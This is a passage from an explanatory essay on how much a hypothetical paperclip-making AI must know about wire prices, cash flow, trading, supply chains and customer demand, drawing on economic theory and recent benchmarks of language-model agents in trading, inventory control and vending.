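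Wire is much easier to price than machines. A single price is enough if every tonne is the same and each extra tonne is worth less to a buyer than the one before. One price per item is also enough when the items are substitutes. So the plant's AI can buy wire much as Hayek describes, but it has to know much more to choose a site, a set of machines and a power connection that are useful only together.

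### What the price of wire leaves out

Some things the plant needs have no quoted price, such as the neighbours' promise to accept night shifts or a spare part that a local workshop could make within days if asked. Quoted prices can also stay the same when supply changes. Hayek admits that prices work less well as they become more rigid, but adds that the other terms of a contract then adjust instead. If the mill keeps its price at $1,000 during a shortage and lets its delivery time grow from one week to four, an AI that reads only prices will not detect the shortage until the wire runs out.

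A price is also of little use to buyers who can't judge the quality of the goods. Suppose a second mill offers wire at $700 a tonne, but the wire is brittle and yields only 600,000 good clips. With $1,000 of other costs, each clip costs about $0.0028 instead of $0.002. The AI can't infer this from the low price, because an unusually efficient mill might charge the same for good wire. It has to test the wire, learn the mill's record or get a guarantee from a firm that will still be in business if the wire fails.

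Hayek's claim that causes don't matter also holds only for decisions about today. Suppose the price jumps to $1,500 when the plant has 14 tonnes in stock and deliveries take a week. If the cause is a strike that will end in seven days, the AI should order nothing until then and save $3,500. If the cause is lasting demand from carmakers, waiting saves nothing and uses up half the reserve. Today's price is the same in both cases. A futures price for next month would help, since traders who know about the strike will already have pushed it below today's price. But exchanges list futures for only some goods and dates, so the AI can't look up the price of wire in 2040 before it builds a second plant.

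The producer could sign a long contract instead, but then it has to know about the supplier. Suppose a mill agrees to deliver a tonne a day for three years at $1,000 a tonne, and the market price rises to $1,500. The mill now gives up $182,500 a year by honouring the contract. It may do so anyway, look for a way out, or go bankrupt, and the producer can't tell which from the contract price.

### An AI large enough to move the price

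So far the plant has been a price-taker, meaning a buyer or seller too small for its own trades to move the market price. Suppose that all buyers together use 100,000 tonnes of wire a day and that the elasticity of supply is 0.5, so a price rise of 1% brings out 0.5% more wire. If other buyers' purchases stay fixed, then for small changes

percentage rise in price = percentage rise in demand ÷ 0.5

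A plant that uses one tonne a day raises demand by 0.001% and the price by 0.002%, or two cents a tonne. The AI can safely ignore that. But if it builds 10,000 such plants, it raises demand by 10% and the price by about 20%, to $1,200 a tonne.

When the AI buys 10,000 tonnes of wire, the quoted price understates the cost of buying more. If the price rises in a straight line, each extra tonne adds two cents to the price of every other tonne. Across 10,000 tonnes that adds $200, so the last tonne costs $1,400 rather than the quoted $1,200. To decide whether to open another plant, the AI has to know how steeply the price will rise, which a price list doesn't show.

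Other buyers, who make fences, springs and nails, will also buy less as the price rises. If they cut their purchases by 0.5% for every 1% rise in price, the price goes up by only about 10%, because the mills produce 5,000 tonnes more and the other buyers use 5,000 tonnes less. Some buyers may hoard wire or sign exclusive contracts with mills, and others may complain to a government, which could ration wire or cap its price. The mills may build new furnaces, or charge more once they realise that this customer will buy at almost any price. A large producer must therefore model how suppliers, rivals and governments respond to it.

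### Sixty days without payment

A plant can have cheap wire, willing customers and perfect machines and still stop because it has run out of cash. Suppose it spends $2,000 a day and its customers pay 60 days later. It needs $120,000 in working capital to cover its costs until the first payment arrives. With only $20,000 in the bank, it would have to stop after 10 days, even if it had sold every clip.

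Growth makes the problem worse. Doubling output takes another $120,000, which the plant needs 120 days to earn at $1,000 a day, so an AI that doubled production as soon as it had the orders could bankrupt a profitable business. The cash the plant needs also depends on payment terms. It needs $180,000 if customers take 90 days to pay, but only $90,000 if they take 60 and the mill gives the plant 30 days to pay. The AI can't get these figures from the price of wire or clips, so it has to learn how long customers actually take to pay and how long the mill will wait.

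A loan would cover the gap cheaply, since borrowing $120,000 at 10% a year costs about $33 a day. But the AI may be unable to borrow at the going interest rate, even though it can buy wire at the going price. A mill paid on delivery needn't care whether the plant survives the year, but a bank does. The bank may refuse to lend at any interest rate, because the borrowers who would accept 40% are often those least likely to repay. The AI therefore has to know what would convince the bank, such as accounts, firm orders and machines that the bank could seize.

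The bank supplies knowledge as well as money. It may know which of the plant's customers pay late, and if it lends against unpaid invoices, its refusal to accept one is a useful warning. The AI can use the bank's services without knowing how the bank raises its funds, just as the bank can provide them without knowing how to bend wire.

Bankruptcy also makes some mistakes much worse than others. An AI that keeps $60,000 too much in reserve postpones making 30 million clips, but if it keeps too little, it may lose the plant and every clip it would have made later. The AI therefore needs some idea of how often two large customers pay late in the same month, as well as the average of 60 days that customers take to pay.

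The plant can hedge against a rise in the price of wire by buying steel futures. Suppose it buys contracts on 90 tonnes of steel at $1,000 a tonne, to match the wire it will use over the next 90 days. If steel and wire both rise from $1,000 to $1,500 a tonne, the plant pays $500 more for each tonne of wire and gains $500 a tonne on the futures. The plant doesn't need to forecast steel prices. It also doesn't need to know who took the other side of the contracts, because the exchange's clearing house guarantees payment. But it needs to know how much wire it will use and how closely the price of its wire follows the price of steel.

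The plant also needs cash to cover losses on its futures. If the price falls to $700, the futures lose $27,000. The plant must pay the exchange that amount immediately, but its savings on wire are spread over 90 days. With $20,000 in the bank, it could go bankrupt before the savings arrive.

### Could the AI pay for its clips by trading?

An AI without customers might get its $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, from trading shares. If it starts with $10.4 million and shares return 7% a year on average, it needs no special knowledge and can hold a fund that tracks the market, though a few bad years at the start could ruin it. With only $100,000, it would have to earn 730% a year, and for that it must know something that other traders don't.

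Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), explain why it is possible but hard to profit from such knowledge. In their model, traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. Anyone can pay to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance, but nobody can learn the rest. Traders who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so the others can infer some of the news from the price. They can't infer all of it because random changes in supply also move the price.

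If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, and prices would then have nothing to reveal. The market instead settles at a point where paying and not paying are equally attractive. For the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, with normally distributed returns and traders whose aversion to risk, a, doesn't depend on their wealth, that point is

variance of the return given the price ÷ variance given the paid information = e^(2ac)

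If ac is 0.05, a trader who sees only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than one who paid for information. Halving the cost of information lowers the figure to about 5%. Traders who buy information earn more before costs, but in equilibrium they are no better off after costs. An AI therefore profits only if it gets better information than its rivals or gets information more cheaply. If every trader can hire a similar AI, most of that advantage disappears because the price comes to reflect the information. The clip plant has its own modest source of information, since it may notice before steel traders do that several mills are delivering late.

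Tests of large language models as traders have found little sign of such an advantage. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market. He divided each run's return into the part earned by holding the market or a popular style of share, and the part left over for picking the right shares, called alpha. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models that traded actively tended to choose companies with good news. But in tests with two of the models, agents did about as well when Wang removed the headlines or swapped in headlines about the wrong company, as one would expect if prices already reflected the published news.

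Several results look much better. 吳 (2026), in *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數*, reports second-hand that ChatGPT returned 77.8% and Grok 60.7% in a six-month contest with virtual money, against about 13% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) describes eight agents that beat a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that a simulated account gained 34.5% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%.

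None of these shows that a language model had information that market prices didn't already reflect. Jia and colleagues ran their account with fixed rules for buying recent winners, without the language models, and at one point it had fallen 26.8% from its peak, against 6.3% for the fund. Models can also do well in historical simulations by recalling their training data. When Wang asked one model how shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, against 0.25 for dates after its training ended. A model can also beat an index without skill at picking shares. *AI cannot pick stocks*, a post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, describes a Tsinghua University test in which five of ten models beat the Chinese market. After the researchers removed the effects of market movements and investment style, share-picking had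 added 0.2% for the best model and lost money for the other nine.

Results in live markets have been worse. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a set of contests in which eight leading models traded US technology shares for two weeks at a time. They lost about a third of their capital overall and made a profit in 6 of 32 results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,505 accounts in which a Qwen model traded the account owners' cryptocurrency for 21 days. Only 16.2% made money, and the median account ended with about half of what it started with. High fees made it unusually hard to profit in that market.

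Barton and colleagues also studied a second group of agents, which traded mostly simulated money at live prices and could borrow to enlarge their bets. The median position was five times the agent's stake in both calm and volatile markets. The exchange closed 3.2% of positions because losses had used up the stake, and these liquidations accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents often calculated in their notes how far the price could move before liquidation, but then bet just as much.

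These tests mostly leave out the strongest current models, so they don't show how much the best AI could earn. However, when Barton and colleagues had several leading models replay 416 decisions from the second group, they found no reliable difference in quality between the models. This suggests that a better model may not be enough at such short horizons. Some investment firms have profited for decades by using statistical algorithms to trade on better information, but they spend heavily on data and research, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model would predict.

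Even an AI with a real advantage in trading would move prices against itself when it placed large orders. To run 10,000 plants with wire at $1,200 a tonne, it would need about $8 billion a year. Wang's benchmark estimates how far an order moves a stock's price by multiplying the stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading. For a stock with 2% volatility, an order for 1% of the day's trading moves the price by 0.2%, and an order for 25% moves it by 1%. The more money the AI needed, the more of its advantage it would lose this way, and the more it would have to know about how other traders respond to its orders.

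## Supply chains: what must be known to keep a plant running

A plant with cash and a good price for wire still stops if the wire arrives late. Its AI has to decide when to order and how much. For a single material such as wire, it can do this with four or five numbers. Those numbers come from past use and deliveries, so they help much less when something new happens.

### Two rules for ordering

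The plant's earlier rule was to order more wire when stock fell to 7 tonnes. This works if the plant uses exactly 1 tonne a day and the wire always arrives in a week. Suppose instead that it uses 1 tonne a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes, and that the lead time (the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods) is nine days. The plant will use about 9 tonnes while it waits, but about half the time it will need more, so it has to hold extra wire as safety stock.

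ASCM's *Safety Stock*, a guide from a supply chain trade association, explains how to work out the amount:

safety stock = Z × standard deviation of daily use × √(lead time in days)

Z depends on how often the AI is willing to run out. At a service level of 98%, the stock lasts until the next delivery in 98% of ordering cycles, and Z is 2.05. The safety stock is then 2.05 × 0.2 × 3, or about 1.2 tonnes, so the reorder point, the level at which the AI should order, is about 10.2 tonnes. The University of Iowa's *Reorder Point* counts wire already on order as well as wire in the store, which keeps the AI from ordering twice.

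If the plant orders 10 tonnes of wire at a time, it goes through about 36 order cycles a year. At a 98% service level, it runs out only about once every 16 months, for five hours on average. Raising the service level to 99.9% takes another 0.6 tonnes of wire, worth about $600, and cuts stockouts to about one in 27 years. Wire doesn't spoil, so an AI with a production goal should probably buy the extra stock.

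But these figures assume that the truck always takes nine days. If the lead time has a standard deviation of two days, the safety stock rises from 1.2 to 4.3 tonnes. This plant therefore gains more from learning how reliable the mill is than from learning exactly how much wire its machines use. According to ASCM, a firm can also hold 38% less safety stock if it accepts a 90% service level and arranges in advance for emergency deliveries in the other 8% of cycles. To do this, the AI would need to know who could deliver wire quickly and what they would charge.

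Goods that spoil or go out of date need a different rule, which takes its name from a newsvendor who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. If each missing unit costs p and each leftover unit costs h, the newsvendor should buy enough to meet demand with probability

p / (p + h)

This is because one more unit is worth buying as long as p times the chance of needing it is greater than h times the chance of not needing it.

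Suppose the plant coats its clips with a lacquer that it must throw away after a week. A tin costs $25 and coats 100,000 clips, so a missing tin costs $100 in profit and a leftover tin costs $25. The AI should buy enough to last the week with probability 100/125, or 80%. If the plant uses 70 tins a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the AI should buy 78. An AI with a production goal and plenty of money would care only about the missing clips, so it would buy more.

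Neither rule depends on why use or deliveries vary. The answer is 10.2 tonnes whether the standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes comes from jammed machines, sick workers or damp weather. This is like Hayek's account of tin, except that the AI reads its own records instead of a price.

The AI does need to know whether one day's use predicts the next, because the square root in the formula is correct only if it doesn't. If a busy day always meant nine busy days, the safety stock would have to be 3.7 tonnes instead of 1.2. The AI can account for this without knowing the cause by measuring how much total use varies from one nine-day period to another.

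As with a rise in the price of wire, the cause matters when the AI decides whether a change will last. Suppose the plant uses 1.2 tonnes a day for a week. The AI should raise the reorder point by 1.8 tonnes if a new machine caused this, but leave it alone if it was chance. The records for that week look the same in both cases, but an AI that remembers buying the machine will know the cause.

### How small changes turn into large orders

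An AI that mistakes chance variation for lasting change also causes trouble for its suppliers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* recounts how Procter & Gamble executives looked into orders for Pampers nappies and found that shop sales varied only moderately but distributors' orders varied a great deal. This increase in the variation of orders further up the supply chain is the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) trace it to four causes: forecasts based on recent demand, inflated orders when buyers expect rationing, batch ordering, and price changes.

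*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) works out how much of the effect comes from forecasting and lead times. In its model, a firm forecasts daily demand by averaging the last p days. Each day it sets a target for its combined stock on hand and on the way, and orders enough to reach it.

Suppose the clip plant does this with a 10-day average and a target of ten days' use. It normally uses and orders 1 tonne a day. One day it uses 1.3 tonnes. The average rises by 0.03 tonnes, so the target rises by 0.3. The AI therefore orders 1.3 tonnes to replace what the plant used and 0.3 to reach the new target, or 1.6 tonnes in total. Ten days later, the unusual day drops out of the average, the target falls again and the AI orders only 0.7 tonnes. The mill's orders rise 0.6 tonnes above normal and later fall 0.3 below it, though the plant's use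 rose by only 0.3 tonnes on a single day.

If demand on different days is independent and symmetric around its average, this gives a lower bound:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on the same work, Chen and colleagues define L as the lead time plus one. They add the extra day because a firm that orders once a day must hold enough stock to last until tomorrow's order arrives, not just today's. A nine-day lead time therefore means L = 10, not 9.

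| Lead time | L | 30-day average | 10-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 9 | 1.78 | 4.42 |
| 9 days | 10 | 1.89 | 5.00 |

With a nine-day lead time and a 10-day average, the variance of the plant's orders is at least five times that of its use, so the typical swing in orders is more than twice the swing in use. A 30-day average reduces that ratio to about 1.4, but takes a month to catch up with a real change. Chen and colleagues note that a firm that never updated its target would cause no bullwhip effect, though it would then have to guess future demand.

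The effect multiplies if each firm forecasts only from the orders it receives. For three such firms in a row, each with L = 10 and a 10-day average, the variance of the third firm's orders is at least 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, times that of the first firm's demand. If all three forecast from the original demand figures, the ratio in the simplest version of the model is 25. The model is less realistic for swings this large, because it assumes firms can return unwanted stock for free. The clip plant can therefore reduce the swings in its suppliers' orders by telling them how much wire it is using, which costs it almost nothing.

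Lead times can make the swings worse in another way, because a firm often has to estimate its lead time too. *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect* (Michna and Nielsen, 2013) shows that this adds two more terms to the ratio. An AI that raises its target whenever a truck is late could thus send an unusually large order to a mill that is already struggling.

AI agents can add instability of their own. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents (large language models that act over many steps) play the beer game, a classic business school exercise. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Shipments usually take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The best set-up used four copies of a small model, Qwen-3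 4B, with shared data, tuned instructions and limits on orders. Its costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams.

However, the agents' orders differed from run to run even when customers bought exactly the same amounts, and the differences grew over time and further up the chain. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Sampling several answers from the model did not eliminate it, but further training on the cost of the whole chain reduced it, as did simple limits such as a fixed budget. The clip plant already has a similar limit, because an AI with $20,000 in the bank can't overreact by ordering 100 tonnes of wire.

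### Policies that learn how much to order

A firm with a million products can't easily write a good rule for each by hand, so large retailers have tried to learn them, mostly with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. This was difficult at first. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers found in 2022 that such networks could match strong traditional rules on some classic problems, but only after extensive tuning, and that specialised policies often beat them. Alibaba had used the method for some products since 2020, but it had to sort them into groups and train a separate model for each group.

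More recent work builds the old rules into the new method. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a paper from Amazon, used what mathematicians had already proved about the best policies to shape the network. They applied deep reinforcement learning to problems that included perishable goods and buying from two sources. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, did something similar at Alibaba. Their network doesn't choose an order directly. It chooses a target, and the order follows from

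order = target − stock in the warehouse and on its way (or zero, if that is negative)

This small change prevents obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is full. In one set of simulations, a method called PPO beat a rival method after 7 training set-ups had been tried, compared with 32 without the change.

Since October 2025, the policy has managed restocking for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. After the main launch in April 2025, imported items spent an average of one day less in stock and domestic items two days less, with no clear change in how often products ran out. Xie and colleagues got these figures by simulating what the old system would have done in the same month. Alibaba estimates that it could reduce its stock of about 5 billion yuan by 350 million and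 save 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. A pilot in 2024 showed a reduction of 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with plenty of room for improvement.

The network takes in 190 facts about each product, which can include coming promotions, the season and recent trends on social media. Training adjusts the policy until it does well on past sales, without building an explicit model of future demand. The policy's knowledge of demand is implicit, which is the kind of knowledge the theorems of Richens and colleagues concern, and here it works on a very large scale.

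It also takes a lot of data. For one internal test, Alibaba trained the network on 50,000 product histories of 90 days each. A clip plant that uses one kind of wire would need more than 12,000 years to collect that many daily records, so its AI would do better to use the formula or a policy trained by someone else. Alibaba retrains about every six weeks on the latest 90 days, which helps the policy follow gradual changes in demand. The training assumes that every order arrives after a fixed delay. Xie and colleagues warn that the policy may keep too little stock if lead times are very random, but in their experience a simpler model is easier to train well, which they say matters more.

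### Language models against a simple rule

A language model can read that a product is swimwear and expect sales to fall in autumn, which an average of last month's sales would not show. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps on 1,320 ordering problems, some invented and some based on sales at the clothing chain H&M. They compared language models with a standard rule and scored each by its profit, as a fraction of what it would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

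When demand varied around a steady average and deliveries took a fixed time, the rule scored 0.80 and the model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.65. The model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend. When each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never, the rule scored 0.15 and the model 0.35. The rule assumes that every order will arrive, whereas the model could work out that one was lost.

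The model was also poor at weighing costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as a leftover item, and in only 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. For the rule, the share rose from 47% to 60%. The best results over all the problems came from showing the model the rule's recommendation and letting the model overrule it. This scored 0.54, against 0.45 for the rule alone and 0.49 for the model alone. Gemini 3 Flash is a small model that newer ones have overtaken, so the exact gaps are probably out of date.

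*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that each ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Other tests have had an AI run a single shop or vending machine. The 20 machines shared one warehouse and stood in places such as factories, universities, housing blocks, hotels and offices. The agent started with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It had to choose which products to stock, set prices, order goods about three days ahead and send staff to fill the machines, at 35 yuan per machine per day. Goods expired after 30 or 90 days, and the agent was fined 1,000 yuan for each expired item sold.

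Shi and colleagues built the simulated customers from six months of sales at 99 real machines. The agents saw what they sold, but had to work out what customers would have bought if the shelves had been full and how demand responded to prices. At the end, Shi and colleagues counted each agent's cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock.

A simple program served as a baseline for the agents. It estimated demand and its variability from the past 30 days, set stock targets using the newsvendor ratio, and restocked every week. It chose products by past sales and adjusted prices through small trials.

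| | Final assets (yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 88.9% | 0.60% |
| Simple program | 210,970 | 64.7% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 60.7% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82.4% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32.5% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42.3% | 0.60% |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. It probably gained from keeping its machines full, since fuller machines attract more customers in the simulation. DeepSeek's agent also kept its machines fairly full, but it spent too much on visits and, after paying for them, earned only about half as much per machine per day. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all days. GPT-6.1 Sol was the worst at pricing, however, and its computing cost about 80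 times as much as that of DeepSeek's agent, very roughly $240 a run against $3.

The failures Shi and colleagues describe are mostly basic. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites, and all 49 of its requests were rejected. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items but had not checked whether they were the right ones. In another run, it placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some had stopped selling. It had 2,158 units of one such product in the warehouse when it ordered 80 more. DeepSeek's agent once paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when it had only three units in all. It corrected the mistake at once, then made the same request five days later.

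To avoid these mistakes, the agents needed to check the stock, compare a cost with a gain and remember what had gone wrong, but they didn't need a deeper theory of why people buy snacks. They also didn't clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the test than early on, though changes in season and stock may partly explain this.

The program did well partly because the people who wrote it had already worked out which numbers matter. Still, those numbers were enough for it to beat four modern language models without any information about snacks. The test was small, with three runs per model, all in the same simulated world. Shi and colleagues chose the price responses themselves and did not check them against real sales. They also left out several of the strongest models, including all of Google's, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's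 GPT Astra. One model they did test beat the program by almost half, so stronger ones may well do better still.

### What delivery records do not show

All these rules, and most of these tests, treat a supplier as a delivery delay that varies. They leave out why a supplier might fail completely and whether another would fail at the same time.

Suppose the clip plant buys from two mills, and each has a 2% chance of shutting down in any month. If the shutdowns are independent, both mills will be shut in the same month about once in 200 years. If half of each mill's shutdowns happen because a steelworks that supplies both has stopped, both will be shut in the same month about once in eight years. The AI can't easily use its own records to tell which case it is in, because in either case the mills won't shut down together in most five-year periods. It could find out by asking each mill where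 it gets its steel.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan stopped a factory in Onahama where the German company Merck made Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint its shimmer. No other factory in the world made it, so Ford, Chrysler and others had to restrict orders for cars in certain colours. Buying paint from several firms did not protect the carmakers, because those firms all got the pigment from the same factory.

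A carmaker that had traced its paint back two steps would have known that losing one factory could stop it selling some of its colours. It could then have bought a reserve of pigment, which takes up little room, or tested similar colours made without it. Production restarted about two months later, so a few months' reserve would have covered most of the gap. Better forecasts of demand for black cars would not have helped, nor would a long record of punctual deliveries.

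Governments can cause the same kind of failure. If a country bans exports of steel wire, orders from its mills that used to arrive in nine days will never arrive, and the AI could not have predicted this from its delivery records. The warning signs are in draft laws and trade disputes. An AI that reads the news could do much better than a formula here, much as the language model did when orders went missing, but Baek and colleagues did not test the model on political disruptions.

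Knowing about substitutes can reduce how much else the AI has to know. If the clip machines can also bend fencing wire after an hour's adjustment, a shortage of clip wire matters much less, and the AI has less need to find out what might cause one. But it has to know that its machines can make the switch, and preferably test this before the shortage starts.

The AI can't trace every supplier. If every firm has ten suppliers, there are up to 1,000 firms three steps back, and some suppliers will refuse to say where they buy or won't know themselves. It makes sense to start with the parts that would stop the plant for longest, which are not necessarily the ones it spends most on. Suppose one workshop makes the steel die that shapes the clips, and replacing the workshop would take 60 days, during which the plant would lose $60,000 in profit. If a spare die costs $5,000, the AI should buy one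 if there is more than a one in twelve chance of needing it. With the spare, it has 60 days to find another workshop or learn to make dies itself, and it doesn't need to trace the workshop's own suppliers.

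## Human demand: how much a producer must know about people

The clip plant sells its clips for $0.003 each. Its AI can check whether that is the best price using only what a clip costs to make and how strongly customers react to price, without knowing what they use the clips for.

### Setting a price from one statistic

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage fall in the quantity sold when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose that ε is the same at every price and greater than 1. If each clip costs c to make, the most profitable price is

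best price = cε / (ε − 1)

With c = $0.002 and ε = 3, this comes to $0.003, which is what the plant already charges.

A rough estimate of ε is enough for the AI to stay in business. If it wrongly believes that ε is 2, it will charge $0.004 and earn twice as much on each clip, but it will sell only about 422,000 a day, so its profit will fall from $1,000 to $844, or by 16%. Overestimating ε by the same amount does less harm. If the AI believes that ε is 4, it will charge $0.00267 and earn $949, provided the plant can make the 1.42 million clips a day it would then sell.

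An AI with a production goal can manage with even less. Suppose the plant has plenty of spare capacity. At $0.003 a clip it takes in $3,000 a day, which pays for 1.5 million clips, of which it sells 1 million. If it charges only what a clip costs, $0.002, it sells 3.375 million a day and takes in $6,750, just enough to make them all. It earns no profit but makes more than twice as many clips. To choose this price, the AI needs to know its own costs and that ε is greater than 1, but not what ε is. (A more patient AI might charge more at first and spend the profit on machines.)

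The AI can estimate ε from past sales or by trying different prices, which takes time. Even good data give rough answers. *Estimating Price Elasticity Matrices* (2026) used 360 weeks of sales of 20 popular drinks at a chain of Chicago supermarkets in the 1990s, and its median error in predicting demand was 34%. Estimation is hard partly because products compete, so a seller also needs cross-price elasticities, which measure how the sales of one product respond to the price of another. The 24 breakfast cereals in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) have 24 ordinary elasticities and 552 cross-price ones. The seller has to infer all 576 from records of what people bought at the prices they faced.

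### Customers who can buy nothing

A choice model keeps track of where customers go when they leave. Suppose the plant sells boxes of 1,000 clips that cost $2 to make, for $3 each. A customer can buy one, buy an equally good box from a rival for $3, or buy nothing. The model gives each option a score V and predicts that

share of customers choosing an option = e^V ÷ (the sum of e^V over all the options)

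If all three scores are zero at current prices, each option gets a third of the customers. If each extra dollar lowers a box's score by 1.5, the plant's elasticity at $3 is 3, as before. When the plant raises its price to $4, its share falls to 10%. Half of the customers it loses go to the rival and half buy nothing. Its profit falls by 40%, compared with 16% in the earlier calculation. Both calculations start from an elasticity of 3 at $3, but in the choice model the elasticity rises with the price. An elasticity measured at one price is therefore reliable only for nearby prices.

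The option of buying nothing makes a large difference to the model's predictions when all prices change together. If the model left it out, the plant and its rival would each have half the customers, and the model would predict that both could charge $4, or $40, without losing a sale. When the option is included, their combined share falls from 67% to 31% if both charge $4. An AI that studied only people who had bought clips could easily leave this option out, because its data would not include anyone who saw the price and bought nothing.

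### What a demand curve leaves out

A demand curve summarises what many customers do while the product and the rules of trade stay much the same. Before the AI launches a plastic-coated clip, it has no sales of that clip from which to estimate an elasticity. It has to guess from similar products or find out what people dislike about the old clips. If the steel leaves rust marks on paper, a coating is probably worth paying for.

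Averages also help very little in a negotiation. Suppose a school district wants 200,000 clips a day and has an offer from a rival at $0.0028 each. An AI that insists on $0.003 loses the contract, but if it finds out about the rival's offer, it can ask for $0.0027 and earn $140 a day. It can't tell from the elasticity across thousands of other buyers what this district has been offered, or whether its purchasing manager would pay a little extra to avoid changing suppliers.

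Fraud can make the demand curve misleading. A buyer who doesn't intend to pay doesn't care about the price, so they look like an unusually keen customer. Suppose a new firm orders 10 million clips on 60 days' credit and then disappears. The plant has spent $20,000 making them, which is all the cash it had in the bank and takes 20 days of normal profit to replace. To avoid this, the AI has to consider why an unknown firm needs so many paperclips.

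The plant also depends on people who aren't its customers. Staff can leave or cut corners, neighbours can object to lorries at night, and officials can decide that a contract or a price is unfair. Setting prices from the demand curve alone can provoke these people. If a flood closes the rival's factory, the AI may calculate that it should double its prices, and it needs to know something about people to expect scrutiny from newspapers and regulators. If regulators close the plant for a month, it loses $30,000 in profit.

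The AI needs to know less about people if it makes clips only for the count and gets its money elsewhere. It has no new products to launch, and no customers to bargain with or be cheated by. But it still has to negotiate for wire, land and electricity, and a mill can cheat it by selling it brittle wire. It also needs staff unless it can automate their work. Public opposition might get worse, because a plant that fills its yard with clips nobody wants has no customers to defend it. A month's closure would reduce the AI's count by 30 million clips.

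### Language models as simulated customers

An AI with no sales data for a new product could ask people about it or ask a language model to play their part. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tests the second approach on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In each survey, 150 to 400 people had rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 to 5. The researchers, who work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each person's age, income and other details, along with a picture of the product.

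When asked for a number, the models mostly answered 3, whereas most people had chosen 4 or 5. The results improved when the models instead wrote a short statement about whether they would buy the product, and a program compared it with reference statements for each point on the scale. GPT-4o's average ratings then correlated with the human averages 90% as strongly as the averages of two groups of real people correlated with each other. This is a good result, since no customer panel can be expected to agree with people much better than people agree with one another.

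Maier and colleagues also tried leaving out the personal details. Gemini's answers then matched the overall spread of human answers very closely, but its correlation score fell from 92% to 50%. So a simulated panel can look realistic but still be poor at telling good products from bad ones. The surveys are also a weak guide to sales, because people gave almost every product an average of about 4 and didn't have to spend any money to say they would probably buy a toothpaste.

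Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, used real purchases instead. They took 100 kinds of trousers that H&M had sold online at several prices, and divided past customers into types by age, spending and habits. They used GPT-5-mini to simulate the 50 most common types and estimate how likely each was to buy each kind of trousers at each price. They then added a 51st type that never buys anything, and used sales of 60 products to work out how common each type was.

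The model's raw answers are no basis for setting a price. Playing a regular customer in one example, it gave a 95% chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99. Taken literally, these answers imply an elasticity of about 0.8, at which a seller can always earn more by raising its price. Huang and Wang therefore also fitted a version that shifts and stretches the probabilities on a log-odds scale to match real sales. This can change the elasticity a great deal. For example, a shift that lowers the 95% to 26% also lowers the 64% to 3%, which raises the elasticity to about 4. The model can thus rank prices sensibly while the elasticity used in the pricing formula comes mostly from the sales data.

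On the 40 products that Huang and Wang had held back, the adjusted version's predictions of daily sales were off by 1.38 pairs on average. The unadjusted version and a conventional statistical model that used the same pictures and descriptions were both off by 1.44, so the gains were small. Huang and Wang also report that their method needed only about 73 observations to find prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue. But they simulated the customers in that test with a version of their own model, so the result shows how fast the method learns when its assumptions are true and provides little evidence about real shoppers.

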